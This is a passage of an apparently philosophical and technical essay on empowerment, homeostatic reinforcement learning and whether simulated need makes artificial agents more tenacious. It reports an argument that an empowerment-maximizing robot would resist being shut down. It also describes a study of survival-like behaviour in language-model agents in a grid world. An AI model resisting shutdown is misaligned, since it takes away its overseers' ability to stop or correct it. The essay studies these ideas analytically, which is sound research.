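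$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the agent's action, $S_{t+1}$ is what it senses next, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action, so empowerment measures how much influence the agent could have, whatever it does.

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and perceive. A maze robot that can sense its position and has four open cells around it has an empowerment of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner of the pocket formed by the U-shaped wall, two of its moves are blocked and leave it in place. It can then bring about only three results, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. A robot that is switched off has an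 empowerment of zero, because nothing it could do makes any difference.

An agent that maximizes empowerment chooses states that leave it more options. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment is a suitable intrinsic value for enactive agents because it applies to any body and needs no external task. They describe it as self-referential, since an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero stays able to keep it there. In their view, a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to prevent people from shutting it down. A robot that maintained only its energy level might not, because someone can switch it off while its battery is full.

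This predicts that an agent will be tenacious in staying operational but not in reaching a particular outcome. The maze robot would leave the cramped pocket but would have no reason to head for the target, and it would tend to avoid a target in a narrow dead end.

Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that maximizing empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious. The precariousness has to come from the agent's dependence on its surroundings. An engineer could give the same formula to a robot that needs no maintenance, and the robot would still have a reason to avoid the off switch, so the predicted resistance comes from what the robot maximizes rather than from a precarious existence.

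### A loop that designers can add

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes a regulator that engineers can wrap around a standard reinforcement learning system. It tracks internal variables, including one labelled "stress", and measures their squared distance from a set point. When stress gets too high, the regulator raises the learning rate so that the agent corrects its behaviour faster. Like Ashby's second loop, it makes the system change more when something goes wrong, but it can be used with almost any learning algorithm.

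*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes variables for an agent's energy, heat and mechanical strain, along with a penalty for leaving their preferred ranges. The designer can adjust a single weight, $\lambda$, that sets how much this penalty counts relative to the task. Suppose a task is worth 20 points and the strain it causes carries a penalty of 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the robot would gain $20 - 5 = 15$ points, so it does the task. With $\lambda = 5$, it would score $20 - 25 = -5$, so it does not.

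*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a situation closer to that of a living body. It defines vulnerability as a feedback loop in which an agent's condition affects its ability to look after itself, so self-care gets harder as the agent deteriorates. For example, a robot might burn 2 units of energy a day and gather an amount equal to 30% of its current store. With 8 units it gathers 2.4 and its store grows, but with 5 it gathers only 1.5, so it has less energy the next day and gathers even less.

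Such a robot would have an urgent reason to search just when it was least able to. Its tenacity might rise as its energy ran low and then collapse as it became weak. An equally capable robot with an assigned goal and a reliable power supply would not have this problem.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, suggests that the approach could contribute to future AI and autonomous robots. If it does, the resulting robustness may come entirely from the added feedback. An agent can use internal variables to detect trouble before its task score falls, and a second feedback loop can make it try something else. Both would be useful even if the agent had nothing to lose.

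Three versions of Di Paolo's robot could separate the effect of the feedback loop from the effect of a threat to the robot's existence. The first would have fixed connections. The second would change its connections when an internal variable left its range, but the variable would have no other effect. The third would also change its connections, but leaving the range would damage the robot and eventually destroy it. If the second and third recovered equally often, any gain over the first would come from the feedback loop. If the third did better than the second, even after allowing for what each had learned in training, the threat to its existence would matter too.

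### The dispute over simulated need

An enactivist can object that even the vulnerable robot would have no real need, because its destruction would be an event in a program. When a simulated cell runs out of catalyst, a number reaches zero and the program counts the cell as dead. The computer keeps running, and someone can restart the cell by resetting the number.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) puts language models in charge of characters in a grid world without telling the models to survive. A character uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it dies when it has none left. Its death does not damage the model that controls it, so if a model protected its character, that could reflect what the model had learned from human writing about survival rather than any need of its own.

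The objection is reasonable as a claim about purpose. A simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, so a simulation of precariousness need not put anything at risk. The objection also fits Froese and Ziemke's requirement that a system must generate its own identity, because a limit imposed by a programmer cannot meet that requirement. But enactivists who build simulations don't have to claim that their agents really care. Egbert and colleagues, for example, presented their simulated cells as a proof of concept for how a simple metabolism could guide behaviour.

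But the objection creates problems for the enactivist view if that view is also supposed to predict behaviour. If simulated needs cannot test the view, then recovery from inverted vision cannot support it either. The cells that abandoned useless food and the agents that stopped drinking when they had had enough also seemed to show signs of need, yet according to the objection they needed nothing. Real precariousness is therefore not necessary for such behaviour.

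An enactivist also cannot dismiss the behaviour itself as merely simulated. Although a simulated meal does not feed anyone, a route that a program finds through a map can be a real route, just as a chess program's moves are real chess moves.

An enactivist could respond by limiting the view to a claim about what purpose is, and accept that a machine without purposes might persist just as well as an organism. No result from these simulations could then refute the view, but it would have no implications for tenacity. Or they could predict that real bodies produce a kind of persistence that simulations fail to reproduce. For example, real bodies wear out in ways no programmer has listed, and cells rebuild the parts they use to act.

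Researchers can test that prediction, but they have to specify the expected behaviour in advance. They could then compare physical robots that have to repair themselves with robots that a technician maintains, giving both the same task and search ability and blocking the usual way to complete the task. If the self-repairing robots found more alternatives, researchers would still have to check whether the difference came from having something to lose or from the extra information that self-repair provides about the robot's condition.
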